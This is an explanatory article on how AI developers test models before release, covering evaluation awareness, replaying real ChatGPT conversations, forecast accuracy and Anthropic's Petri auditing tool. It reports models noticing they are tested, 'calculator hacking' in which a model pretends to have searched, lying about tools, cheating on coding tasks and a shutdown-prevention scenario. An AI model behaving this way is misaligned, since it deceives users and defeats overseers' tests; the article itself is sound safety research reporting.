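Testers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to see whether it mentions being tested without being prompted. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That drop is hard to interpret because a model can detect a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reports that awareness of being tested is significant in Claude Mythos 5 and "not always verbalized". Anthropic's researchers found signs of suspicion in the internal activity of an earlier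 model, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's results.

A test that finds little misbehaviour is much less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research rarely saw misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. But Apollo also saw more evaluation awareness, and concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to the newsletter Transformer.

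### Replaying old conversations with a new model

One remedy is to test a new model on conversations people have already had with an older one, much as Waymo replays recorded traffic with new driving software. OpenAI published an early version of this method, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. Williams and colleagues describe the later version, which they call deployment simulation.

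Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses software to pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. The software deletes everything after the chosen message, including the old model's reply, and the new model writes its own. Another language model follows written instructions to check that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. A separate automated audit looks for misbehaviour that isn't on the list. After the release, OpenAI checks the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those it forecast from the test.

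The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account details and other identifying information, and the paper reports only totals. The researchers also left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. That left about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample is representative of only one part of ChatGPT's use, so failures that arise mainly in business use or with uploaded documents could be more or less common overall than in the sample.

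### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a model fails in 1 conversation out of 10,000. By the same formula as for the injury filter, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. The chance rises to 95% at about 30,000 conversations, which would contain three failures on average. Testers could easily dismiss three odd replies, and they need about 157,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten. To estimate the failure rate to within about 20%, they need nearly a million.

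These numbers are correct only if the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader catches only half of the failures, testers need twice as many conversations. If it catches them all but also flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real failures.

Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for their audit of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the audit had at least a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurred at least once per 35,000 replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 message in 200,000.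 A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Calculator hacking

The replays exposed one new kind of failure, though only after GPT-5.1's release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way its developers didn't intend. The researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1 with older conversations and found the behaviour in their audit, so the same audit would have caught it before release.

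The result shows that replaying old requests can reveal behaviour that the old model never displayed. But it involves only one, fairly common failure, and Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so it did not add a second example.

### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. This table shows some of the later forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

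| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. It almost disappeared in the replays but actually became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

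To find the cause, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and replayed them using the same model. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main difference it suspected.

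The forecasts should also beat the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, but their average score was no better. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't rely on the forecasts only for those kinds, because nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. But a developer who assumes no change gets no warning of an increase, whereas the replays showed that lying about tools was about to triple.

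The replay forecasts look best when compared with OpenAI's older tests. They predicted the direction of large changes correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the older tests. But three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content, where every model had scored zero, so those tests predicted no change. With small changes included, the replays were right 20 times out of 27 and the older tests 16 times.

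### Whether models take a replay for real use

Williams and colleagues also measured how test-like the replays seemed to GPT-5.2. They compared both real conversations and replays with ordinary tests, including coding tasks, competition mathematics and alignment tests.

| | Real use | Replays | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls the conversation a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
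| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

GPT-5.2 classified about 95% of the replays as real use, the same share as for real conversations. Many of the real conversations it classified as tests came from people who were trying out the chatbot or doing schoolwork. The ordinary tests were easy to recognise, mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

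In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself, whereas before a real release, a new model continues conversations written by an older one. Which model wrote a conversation can affect how much it seems like a test. When Li and colleagues had six models judge coding conversations written by one another, the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, and all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Having the judging model rewrite as many as nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which is roughly what OpenAI did. The effect is a greater concern for an outsider who replays ChatGPT conversations with another company's model.

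Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to files, networks and other programs that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw the real ending of a session beside the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where guessing would give 50%.

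OpenAI now includes results from such simulations in its release reports. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Petri: one model invents scenarios for another

Anthropic's Petri, a free tool from October 2025, generates test conversations without needing past ones. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction, for example to give a coding assistant a test that no program can pass and forbid the assistant to edit the test. An auditor model fills in the details, plays the user and the tools, and talks to the model under test for many turns. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript.

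The details the auditor invents often reveal that the conversation is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. The first is a realism filter, a model that reads each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it and sends back any that seem implausible. The second is better seeds, which include specific names and places and introduce opportunities for wrongdoing later and less conspicuously. On Claude models, the filter reduced stated awareness of the test by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall as well, but has no firm evidence of how much.

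Testers can't remove every clue that a conversation is a test. To find out whether a model would abuse unusual authority, a tester has to give it unusual authority, which is suspicious in itself. Making the clues subtler also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, so a lower score can mean that the clues were too subtle rather than that the model behaves better.

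Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. A judge model compared each invented session with a real one and had to pick out the test. In scenarios designed to elicit cheating on a coding task, the judge mistook the invented session for the real one 4.6% of the time before the change and 32.8% after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic scenarios as in the original ones. Perhaps suspecting a test has little effect on whether the model cheats, or perhaps the scenarios were still not convincing enough to make a difference.

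Real materials helped much less when the scenario was outlandish. In one scenario, a model received information that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With real materials alone, this scenario almost never passed as real to the judge. With a rewritten seed, it passed 15.0% of the time, and adding the materials raised that only to 19.3%. The judge also tended to treat real conversations as artificial when users had made harmful requests. A realism score can therefore penalize the situations that testers most need to examine, even when they do occur.

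Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic says that Dish, an add-on to Petri's third version, tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use.

### Replayed against invented conversations

For rare harms, inventing scenarios is far more efficient than searching real conversations. A researcher can stage an attempted shutdown or a conspiracy between AI agents as often as necessary, however seldom it happens in use. But Petri's scores can't be used to estimate how often a model will misbehave, because they depend on the mix of seeds, which Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Like human red teams, Petri also covers only situations that somebody thought to write down, so it misses the requests in real traffic that no tester would think of.

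Real conversations also contain users' reactions, which can point to failures that nobody has defined. OpenAI had models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour.

Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could find rarer failures in real traffic by sampling a risky kind of conversation 100 times as often as it occurs. They would then divide the number of failures in it by 100 when calculating the overall rate. This works only if testers already know which conversations are risky and the traffic includes some.

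Replaying conversations raises privacy problems that Petri mostly avoids, because it uses what people wrote to a chatbot, sometimes about their health or their families, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to a chatbot. With 100,000 of these, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, so outsiders can get a rough picture without access to private chats.

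Petri 2.0 and replaying real conversations require different kinds of work. Petri 2.0 runs only 362 conversations per model, two for each of its 181 seeds, and Anthropic says that testing a new idea takes minutes of a researcher's time. But people have to keep writing and repairing seeds. Replaying requires extensive work on software, and then a grader has to read hundreds of thousands of replies. Once the software is built, a larger sample mainly requires more computing.

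Replays are more realistic in ordinary chat because a person wrote the user's messages. The gap is harder to measure for coding agents. OpenAI's simulated endings fooled a judge 49.5% of the time and Petri's scenarios did so 32.8% of the time, but these figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's judge compared two endings of the same real session, while Petri's auditor had to invent the whole session.

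### Uses that past traffic doesn't contain

A replay can show how a new model answers old requests, but it can't include requests that people will make only because the new model can fulfil them. If the old chatbot couldn't manage a bank account, its users had little reason to ask it to, so even a large sample of their conversations will contain few examples of what can go wrong when a chatbot manages one.

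In OpenAI's forecasts, changes in what people asked caused only modest errors. But the four models belonged to one series and came out within about seven months, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in the models' abilities.

Replays also stop after one reply, so they leave out how a user responds to the new model. This might matter for harms that build up over a long exchange, such as emotional reliance, which was three times as common with GPT-5.4 as forecast. But the researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating several turns in early experiments, and they attribute most of their large errors to the replay software.

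Several incidents occurred when OpenAI's staff used a model with a new ability to work on its own for long periods. The company paused that use and wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that when the model improved on those tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. The company restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra for a period before letting most employees use it as a coding agent. Such a period provides the first real examples of how people use new abilities, although software engineers at an AI company are a poor sample of the model's later users.
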